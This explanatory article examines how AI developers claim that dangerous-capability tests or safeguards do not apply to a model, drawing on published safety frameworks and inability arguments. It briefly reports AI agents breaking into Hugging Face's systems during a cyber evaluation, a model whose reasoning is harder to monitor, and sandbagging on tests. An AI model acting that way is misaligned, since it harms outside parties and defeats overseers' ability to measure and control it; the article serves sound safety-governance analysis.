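# When AI developers say a hazard or test does not apply to their model: how such claims are made and checked

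## Why it matters whether a test or safeguard applies

Companies that build advanced AI models test many of them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and promise extra protections for any model that has one. An exclusion claim is a developer's statement that one of these hazards, tests or protections does not apply to its model. The developer may say that the model is too weak to do the harm, that it barely differs from one the company has already tested, or that the company's rules do not cover that kind of model. Many of these claims are true and prevent unnecessary work, but if one is false, the developer may release a dangerous model to the public without the protections it promised.

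### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one at its release in September 2026, when the company described it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as newer ones overtake it.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. The biology tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover five stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, starting with the idea, and include topics such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

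Test scores mean little until someone decides how much ability is too much. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

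Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which use capability thresholds.

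Developers usually publish a system card (sometimes called a model card) with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also reports that the model's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, which makes the model harder to monitor.

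A safety case is more demanding because its author has to explain why the test results show that the system is safe enough. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a very short safety case, a developer might argue that a chatbot is safe to offer to the public because it cannot help a novice make a pathogen. The evidence would be that the chatbot failed a test much easier than the real task, even when skilled testers tried to make it pass. An argument that rests on what a model cannot do is called an inability argument. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a safety case once a model reaches what the company terms a Critical Capability Level.

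### Promises with a condition

Most of these frameworks are conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's current policy, once summarized the approach as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place," a line that commenters quote on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy in the same terms. For example, if a model exceeded a certain level of capability in biology, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

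In OpenAI's framework, the consequences of reaching a capability threshold depend on the hazard. A model at the High threshold for biology needs security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. A model at the High threshold for cybersecurity needs both of these, plus protections against the model itself misbehaving before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. At the Critical threshold for any hazard, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

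Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a table that matches thresholds to safeguards, but the company now commits itself to only some of those safeguards and recommends the more ambitious ones to the industry as a whole. Somebody still has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

If a developer decides that its model has not reached the threshold, the review ends. OpenAI's reviewers may then recommend "no further action." Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model is below all the company's thresholds, reasoning that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to cause severe harm. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that was far enough from the thresholds. The company could release a model that had passed one only after putting the stronger safeguards in place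 and making a follow-up assessment, which takes much more work.

OpenAI's work on Astra shows how much of a burden a developer avoids when safeguards do not apply. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company could not rule out Critical capability in the model, which was still in development. Although OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was over the threshold, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and monitoring was using computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical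 finding on September 1 and reported delays to parts of both development and release.

Some of that disruption came from an incident earlier in the summer, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks while it hardened its infrastructure. But the extra monitoring of Astra and the strictest security rules resulted from the threshold, and a model judged clearly below it would not have been subject to them.

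Such costs give a developer a reason to find that its model is below the threshold, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it had this incentive. Under its old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, list this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

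The developer also usually makes the finding. At OpenAI, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Senior management can accept or reject it, under the oversight of a board committee. The same group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version of DeepMind's policy an improvement overall, but says that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability."

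Developers do not always act on the financial incentive to report that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI declared Astra Critical at considerable expense. Anthropic says it added safeguards where its tests left real doubt about a threshold, and that it has used its stronger set on relevant models since May 2025. Developers also have reputations to protect. Still, a company saves money when it finds that its model is below a threshold, so readers have good reason to ask what evidence supports the finding.

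### Absent, untested, uncovered

Suppose a company called Fenwick releases Heron Mini, a small model for answering customers' questions. Fenwick made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, in this case the company's main model, Heron. A reader of the system card wants to know whether Heron Mini could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Fenwick might write any of these sentences:

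- "We tested Heron Mini for this capability and found it absent."
- "We did not test Heron Mini, because the capability could not be present."
- "Our safety framework does not cover Heron Mini."

All three result in a release without extra safeguards, but they give the reader very different information. If the only explanation on a card is "not applicable", the reader can't tell which of the three is meant.

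If Fenwick found the capability absent, someone has tested this model on relevant tasks. A reader who suspects that the questions were too easy or that the testers made too little effort can ask about the questions, the scores and the pass mark. OpenAI's procedure produces findings of this kind. Every model that its framework covers goes through automated tests, each with a score set in advance that would indicate a possible problem. If the model stays under those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High capability. The automated tests use easier tasks as proxies for the real hazard, so "absent" here means that the model scored low on those tasks.

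If Fenwick did not test Heron Mini, the reader can only infer that it is below the threshold, because Heron was and a small imitation is unlikely to surpass the original. OpenAI applies a default of this kind. Models that it distills, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This seems sensible as a default, but the inference about Heron Mini depends on Heron's own result being sound and on nothing in Heron Mini's training having added to its abilities. If Fenwick had gone on to train the small model on a large collection of virology papers for a pharmaceutical client, the inference would fail, and Fenwick would have no test score showing this.

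The sentence about coverage describes Fenwick's rules, and it could be true whether Heron Mini is harmless or dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, lets the company skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold. That exemption depends on who receives the model and implies nothing about what the model can do.

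OpenAI's rule on scope is harder to interpret. Its framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the associated risks. A model can therefore fall outside the framework because it is too weak to come near the threshold, or because it is dangerous but the company already has suitable safeguards. To decide that a model has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, someone must judge its abilities, perhaps without testing them. A statement that the framework does not apply may then rest on an untested claim about capability, without giving readers the reasons for that claim.

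### The cost of each error

A developer can mistakenly rule out a real hazard. If Heron Mini could in fact guide a novice through making a pathogen, Fenwick would have no filters on biology questions and no monitoring for users who ask them, and its security might be too weak to prevent theft of the model's weights. The mistake can also go uncorrected, because a company that does not look for a kind of misuse is less likely to notice it.

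Safeguards, like tests, may cover only some models or activities. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or other use of a model with tools. In its August account, the company does not blame the break-in on that limit, but it describes a wider rule adopted afterwards. The rule requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

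The opposite error is to test and guard everything. A model that only turns speech into text does not need to be tested on planning cyberattacks, and an update that tidies the formatting of answers does not need a new laboratory study. Thorough evaluations need scarce specialists, such as biologists who can judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. Testing a harmless product leaves them less time for products whose risks are uncertain. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

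Unneeded safeguards also do harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also hold back some agencies and businesses trying to repair their own vulnerabilities during a wave of AI-assisted attacks. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks for a model it had found to be over the Critical threshold. Applying the same limits to a model far below any such threshold would disrupt work without any benefit.

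For these reasons, nearly everyone who writes such policies allows some exclusions. Google DeepMind does its full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Anthropic suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, and that whoever decides which developers must supply one should try to spare smaller companies needless work. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, starts with cheap preliminary tests.

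Quick tests give good evidence that risk is low as long as models fail them. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so those tests no longer strongly support a claim that the risk is low. Passing them does not establish that the risk is high either, and the company calls this the "zone of ambiguity." A developer in that position risks either testing needlessly or wrongly deciding that a test or safeguard does not apply. Needless testing immediately takes the developer's time and money, and customers notice the wait. The second error has no effect on the developer on the day of release, and much of the harm could fall on people who have never used the model.

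## The forms an exclusion claim takes

If Fenwick leaves Heron Mini untested, it must have a reason to think a test is unnecessary. Real developers have said that a model was not advanced enough to need a safety report, that it was nearly the same as an older one, or that it was only an experiment. They have also dropped whole hazards from their policies, and reserved the right to relax safeguards if a competitor releases something dangerous. Some have given no reason. The reasons developers give rest on different assumptions, so evidence that refutes one may not bear on another.

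### The model is not advanced enough

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), the company said the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, but published no system card for it. Shaokyi Amdo, a spokesperson, said OpenAI would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model."

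The reasoning is presumably that dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable models, so if those are below the thresholds, a less capable model should be too. This argument requires that someone has assessed the stronger models, and that the new model is weaker than they are at the tasks that matter for the hazard. It would fail for a model that trails overall but leads in one dangerous specialty. GPT-4.1's programming results made this a reasonable concern, since programming skill helps with finding and exploiting software flaws.

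The day after GPT-4.1 launched, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If so, OpenAI had a good argument that GPT-4.1 was very probably below the thresholds as well.

That answer works only while a company's best models are below its thresholds. OpenAI has since found that Astra is over the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and a model could be well behind Astra and still reach High. OpenAI's framework also doesn't define "frontier model". It covers every frontier model that the company plans to release and gives two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3, as examples.

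Jurinčić, whose team at the security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1, told CyberScoop that he saw less difference than OpenAI did between safety testing for frontier models and for fine-tuned ones. He expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1 whatever OpenAI called it, because OpenAI's marketing compared it with the company's most popular model among businesses. His team needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well with the new model. He thought less specialized companies would reuse their old instructions and take on any new vulnerabilities that resulted. These are ordinary security failures, much less serious than the severe harms in OpenAI's framework, but a customer might reasonably look for tests of them in a system card.

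OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month after it let software developers build on the model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that the company had also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website for the results of its internal safety tests, and promised to publish them more often.

OpenAI now has a second rule on scope, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote this framework to meet its legal duties, and it covers models that California law defines as frontier models or EU law defines as posing systemic risk. That coverage depends on legal thresholds for computing power. The Preparedness Framework has no such threshold, so a model can be covered by one framework but not the other.

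### It has barely changed

OpenAI's framework covers a distilled model or a minor update only if it shows "unexpectedly significant increases in capability," and OpenAI requires its automated tests only for models the framework covers. If a distilled or fine-tuned model gains a dangerous ability, OpenAI may therefore never learn that the model should no longer be excluded, unless somebody tests it anyway or a user discovers the ability.

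Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a more measurable rule. Anthropic repeated its comprehensive assessment if a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated since that assessment. Effective compute counts both the computing power spent on training and improvements in training methods. Anthropic used months for the second condition because it had no precise way to measure what those techniques added. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could order an assessment anyway.

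Measuring from the last full assessment ensures that small upgrades trigger a new assessment once their combined effect is large enough. Suppose a company makes three updates, and each raises effective compute by a factor of 1.6. No single update comes near a factor of four, but together they raise effective compute by a factor of about 4.1 (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6), so the third update triggers an assessment. If the company compared each update only with the one before, it could keep making updates of this size indefinitely without triggering an assessment.

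Fourfold growth in effective compute is still a crude signal. Effective compute tracks general ability, but a company might teach a model a good deal of virology with a small fraction of the compute used in its original training.

The July 2026 version of the policy relies more on judgment. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall dangers from all its models available to the public at the time. Between reports, a new public model needs its own analysis only if Anthropic determines that it is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly." When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it similarly promised a report on the risk of sabotage by the model itself for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5, and it published one for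 Claude Opus 4.6.

Under the new rule, a claim of similarity can delay the analysis of a public model by some months but cannot prevent it. Anthropic may, however, analyze similar models as a group. The EU's code of practice has a comparable allowance for "similarly safe or safer" models, and OpenAI lists this allowance among its grounds for not updating a report.

### It is only an experiment

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 with the label "experimental" and without a model card. The company said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short one in mid-April, about three weeks after the public started using the model.

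An experimental label supports an exemption if it means that few people can use the model, or that the developer knows who the users are and can quickly withdraw the model. Google DeepMind's current exemption for low-risk releases fits this reasoning, since one of its examples is a release to a few trusted testers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was labelled experimental but was open to the public, so the label described Google's plans for the product and did little to limit who could misuse it. Google may well have tested the model thoroughly before release, but without a model card outsiders could not tell what the tests found.

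A model with tools can do damage during its own testing even if nobody outside the company can use it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. According to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Outsiders had little chance to challenge that judgment because OpenAI had not released the model.

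Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analyzed. The rule sets no deadline for making that determination.

### The policy leaves the hazard out

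A developer can also exclude a hazard for all its models at once. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, for which it sets no capability thresholds.

OpenAI fully tracks a hazard only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the AI capability to harm, the harm must be severe, and the company must be able to measure the capability. People must not already be able to cause the harm in the same way with older tools, such as those of 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to prevent once it is under way.

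A hazard can fail one of these criteria and still be very dangerous. OpenAI's reasons for moving nuclear weapons to a different risk category include physical barriers that affect how likely the harm is, such as the difficulty of getting the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs. OpenAI also argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This limits what OpenAI can test, but it isn't evidence that its models are safe. The company still trains its models to refuse requests for help with building weapons, and it tests those refusals.

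OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need a response from society as a whole, and that the hazard does not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the need for a wider response does not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. He quoted the company's former Critical threshold for persuasion, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. A model with that power seems capable of causing severe harm. The case for tracking milder persuasion is weaker. Fortune (2025) cited research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and noted that persuasiveness is not necessarily dangerous in itself.

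OpenAI's framework for legal duties lists harmful manipulation again, but without the graded risk tiers that the company uses for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework does not name a level of manipulation ability that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

The definition of severe harm also affects what a policy covers. The definition in OpenAI's framework for legal duties covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall far short of the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework's definition.

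Some changes of this kind are easy to miss. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the table in its July 2026 policy lists only chemical and biological ones. In May 2025, the month it began using its stronger safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to protect against. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." A customer told only that Anthropic met the standard would not know about the change.

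### Someone else has already released it

Suppose a competitor has released a model that helps novices make pathogens, with almost no safeguards. Fenwick might concede that its own model is dangerous but argue that strong safeguards on it prevent very little harm, because people who cannot get help from Fenwick's model can use the competitor's. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what already exists.

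The Preparedness Framework makes room for this argument. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that hazard. It sets three conditions:

- OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
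- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument holds only if the competitor's model is about as good at the dangerous task, is as easy to get, and is likely to remain available. If the competitor withdraws the model a month later, the justification no longer applies. A second poorly guarded model can also add risk, for instance if it is cheaper or succeeds at a step where the first one fails.

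Fortune reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does set a minimum level of safeguards, but that level depends on the least careful developer. A company with far stronger safeguards than a rival could weaken them until they were only slightly stronger, and other companies could do the same. The first condition ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

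A less visible form of the argument needs none of the three conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the existing risk from other companies' models. Under the framework, OpenAI does not use this reasoning for the earlier question of whether a model has reached the High threshold for biology. There, it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's recent release does not raise the baseline.

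Anthropic also allows arguments from marginal risk but requires wider approval for them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a Risk Report themselves. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds relatively little to the risk from the whole industry.

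### No reason at all

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In the accompanying paper, DeepSeek reported results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but no tests of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. It also did not argue in the paper that such tests were unnecessary.

Critics have nothing to refute in a case like this. Without a test result, readers can only treat the capability as unknown, not low. The missing test matters more when a model's weights are open, because users can retrain the model and the developer cannot recall it. OpenAI therefore includes fine-tuning among the methods its testers should use if it plans to release a model's weights.

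A developer that doubts the value of a test can still run it. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. The system card includes tests of the model in ordinary conversation, although OpenAI considered them unrepresentative of how people would use it. Readers could therefore decide how much the results mattered. OpenAI also claimed that one safeguard did not apply because the model lacked a second capability, and that claim led to a public dispute.

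### Two hard cases

Suppose Fenwick also builds Heron Bio, a small model trained only on genetic sequences. The training takes so little computing power that the model falls below every legal cutoff, so Fenwick can truthfully say that Heron Bio is not a frontier model.

The usual argument from that fact assumes that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest general-purpose models, and a specialist model may be an exception. Heron Bio cannot hold a conversation, and a novice could do little with its output, so it would probably not meet OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology. But it might help an expert design a more dangerous virus, and a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If that were plausible, a rule like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would cover Heron Bio, but a rule based only on computing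 power would not. Fenwick could not appeal to similarity either, because its test results for Heron, a chatbot, are weak evidence about a model that works with genetic sequences.

Heron Mini presents a different difficulty if Fenwick later lets it run code, search scientific databases and place orders with suppliers. At release it could only answer questions, and Fenwick reasonably assumed that it could do nothing Heron could not. With these tools the product can do more, even though the weights have not changed. OpenAI tests for some abilities of this kind, including whether a system can order the materials for a biological weapon over the internet. Its framework also covers significant new features on an existing model if they mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

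Fenwick therefore has to compare whole systems, including their tools. If it tested Heron without tools, the result does not show that Heron Mini is safe with them, even if Heron is the stronger model. The similarity claim may have been sound at release, but Fenwick needs new evidence to keep relying on it.

### Who decides, and under which rules

Company insiders make most of these decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles unclear questions of scope, but OpenAI's leadership can appoint the group's members and make decisions without it. A board committee can review those decisions, and the full board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not focus on whether Anthropic's conclusions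 were right.

The rules can change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework dates to December 2023, according to Constantin, and OpenAI said it no longer fits the systems the company is building. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but it was still applying that version when it declared Astra Critical on September 1.

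A developer that calls a model out of scope should name the version of the policy it is using. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a reader who checks an old claim against the current text may be looking at a different rule.

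## How a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Many exclusion claims ultimately depend on someone having tested a model and found it too weak to be dangerous. Fenwick's claim about Heron Mini, for example, is only as sound as its finding about Heron, the larger model.

That finding depends on an inability argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a standard form of this argument, which comes down to four premises:

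1. The developer has identified the ways in which attackers could use the model to cause severe harm.
2. For each of these, it has chosen test tasks that the model would have to manage in order to cause the harm.
3. The model had at least as much help in the tests as a real attacker could give it.
4. The model failed the tasks.

If all four premises are true, attackers can't use the model to cause the harm, so a critic has to dispute one of them. Clymer and colleagues add that the model must stay this weak for as long as it is in use, even if it learns from its users or someone modifies it.

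The argument is about what the model can do without any safeguards. Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is a baby who can't walk yet, the diamond is safe even in an unlocked room. They call this an inability argument, whereas arguing that the diamond is safe because the robber is in jail is a control argument. A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack therefore doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

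### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it while working at GovAI and the UK government body now called the AI Security Institute. The template shows what a developer would have to establish, but it contains no test results because the system it describes is hypothetical.

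The template starts with the claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk and breaks it into a tree of more specific claims, until evidence can support them directly. The first split is by hazard, with branches for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. The template develops only the cyberattack branch, which it splits into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones. It then splits conventional attacks into risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target.

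One branch concerns a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit flaws in the computers that run critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies. This attacker might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has several weeks and a budget of up to $1,000. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise such a person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The table follows this branch downward, and its last column lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. The developer must answer them before anyone can rely on that step.

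| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the risk models that matter | Research on attackers; review by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The test tasks and pass marks reflect the real skill | Experiments with people of each skill level; expert judgment | Evaluators may choose tasks that the system does badly; separate scores may miss what several skills achieve together |
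| The system scored below the apprentice mark | Test results; an independent check of them | Evaluators may have run or read the test wrongly |
| The evaluators tried hard enough to make it succeed | Records of their work; comparison with the best public methods | Attackers may have better methods or data |
| The system did not fail on purpose | Further training on examples of success | This training may not bring out everything the system can do |

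The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can grade them instantly by checking whether the solver found the string. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass marks, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search to help.

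Evaluators can test a model working alone, test it working with a human helper, or measure how much better people do a task when they can consult it. Goemans and colleagues want developers to consider more than one of these setups. An attacker with some technical skill could build the model into an agent, a program that acts on its own, and the agent might achieve more than the attacker could by asking the model questions.

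Laying out the argument in a table lets a critic of Fenwick say which row is weak. It also shows that the argument depends on all five claims being true. The template treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If each claim were 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 77%. If one were false, the system might well still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show that.

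### Routes to harm that nobody tested

Dividing attacks into conventional and novel ones covers every possible attack by definition, but all the unforeseen attacks fall into the novel category, which nobody can test for. Under the template, the developer should handle novel attacks by monitoring how people use the system, revising the safety case if a new danger appears, and being able to take the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could come faster than the response, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. This part of the argument is a promise to react, which a developer cannot fully keep if it has published its model's weights.

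For known attacks, the template recommends that developers at least test the easiest risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. If a system can't help with the simplest harmful attack, it probably can't help with a harder one, so testers don't need a complete list of attacks.

This assumes that models and people find the same things easy. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubt that this will always be true. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that people miss. Heron Bio, Fenwick's model of genetic sequences, could likewise fail every easy test and still be dangerous.

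For human attackers, though, the testers only have to be about as good at finding routes as the attackers are, so they don't have to find every one. Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer work out who those attackers might be, what resources they have and how determined they are. Matching a data analyst with $1,000 seems achievable, but matching a foreign intelligence service is much harder because its best methods are secret.

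### Tasks that stand in for the real thing

A developer can check for a dangerous ability with a proxy evaluation, a test of something safer or easier to measure that stands in for that ability. For example, it would be irresponsible to have someone make a bioweapon to find out whether a model can help. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead asking the model a set of questions about bioweapon development, with 50% correct as the threshold. For the risk that a model could survive and copy itself on the internet, they give the example of testing whether it can set up an account on a website for paid online work.

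Goemans and colleagues ask for proxy tasks that strongly indicate real-world skill. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set a stricter standard, that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Otherwise a model could fail the proxy and still do the dangerous task another way. A written virology test would often fall short of this standard, because a model might do badly on it from memory but still give good laboratory advice after looking things up.

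Few proxies test an ability that is strictly necessary for the harm, so developers usually need what Clymer and colleagues call a margin of safety. If the model fails even at easy versions of the dangerous task, or at single steps of it, a modest error in the choice of proxy doesn't matter much. The margin also gives some protection against later improvements, such as better software around the model.

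The margin is difficult to measure because doing so requires a scale of task difficulty. One popular scale is the time a task takes a skilled person. METR uses it to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this scale against the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model therefore needs to improve much less to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If Fenwick reported that Heron could do only tasks a tenth as long as a dangerous one, the margin could be large or very small, depending on how long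 the dangerous task was.

### Testers against attackers

The third premise concerns whether testers got as much out of the model as attackers could. Attackers with better prompts, better tools or more patience may get the model to do tasks it failed in the laboratory. Critics challenge this premise more often than any other because testers commonly fail to draw out a model's full abilities.

Testers can use a version of the model that never learned to refuse dangerous requests, and they can train it further on the test tasks, whereas members of the public may have only monitored access to the finished product. Clymer and colleagues call further training on human demonstrations the gold standard for an inability argument, but they say researchers don't understand well when it works.

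Barnett and Thiergart accept that such advantages could, in principle, make the premise true for misuse. But the advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then do everything the testers did. An inability argument for a closed model can thus depend on the company's security, even though the argument is supposed to hold without safeguards. For example, Fenwick could truthfully say that nobody using Heron through its website could get dangerous help, even if someone who stole the weights could.

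How much effort a developer must put into drawing out a model's abilities also depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues would accept limited effort if the risk model involves unskilled attackers, but they ask for the best available methods if it involves skilled ones. Their template mostly leaves sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, to future work. In 2024 they judged models at the time very unlikely to be capable of it.

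### What a run of failures proves

The last premise, that the model failed the tasks, is less certain than it looks because the test only samples what the model might do. For example, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will usually fail ten in a row.

If the model's true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

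p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Suppose Fenwick gives Heron 60 attempts at breaking into a practice network, and Heron fails every time. The formula gives an upper bound of 4.9% on its success rate. If the true rate were higher than that, a run of 60 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. But the rate could still be 4.9%, in which case an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Fenwick would need 299 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

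Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on the harm. A hacker's software can try hundreds of times and check automatically whether it got in, so 1% may be all the hacker needs. A novice following laboratory advice could spend weeks on each wrong answer without knowing which step had failed. The same rate would therefore be much more reassuring for laboratory advice than for hacking.

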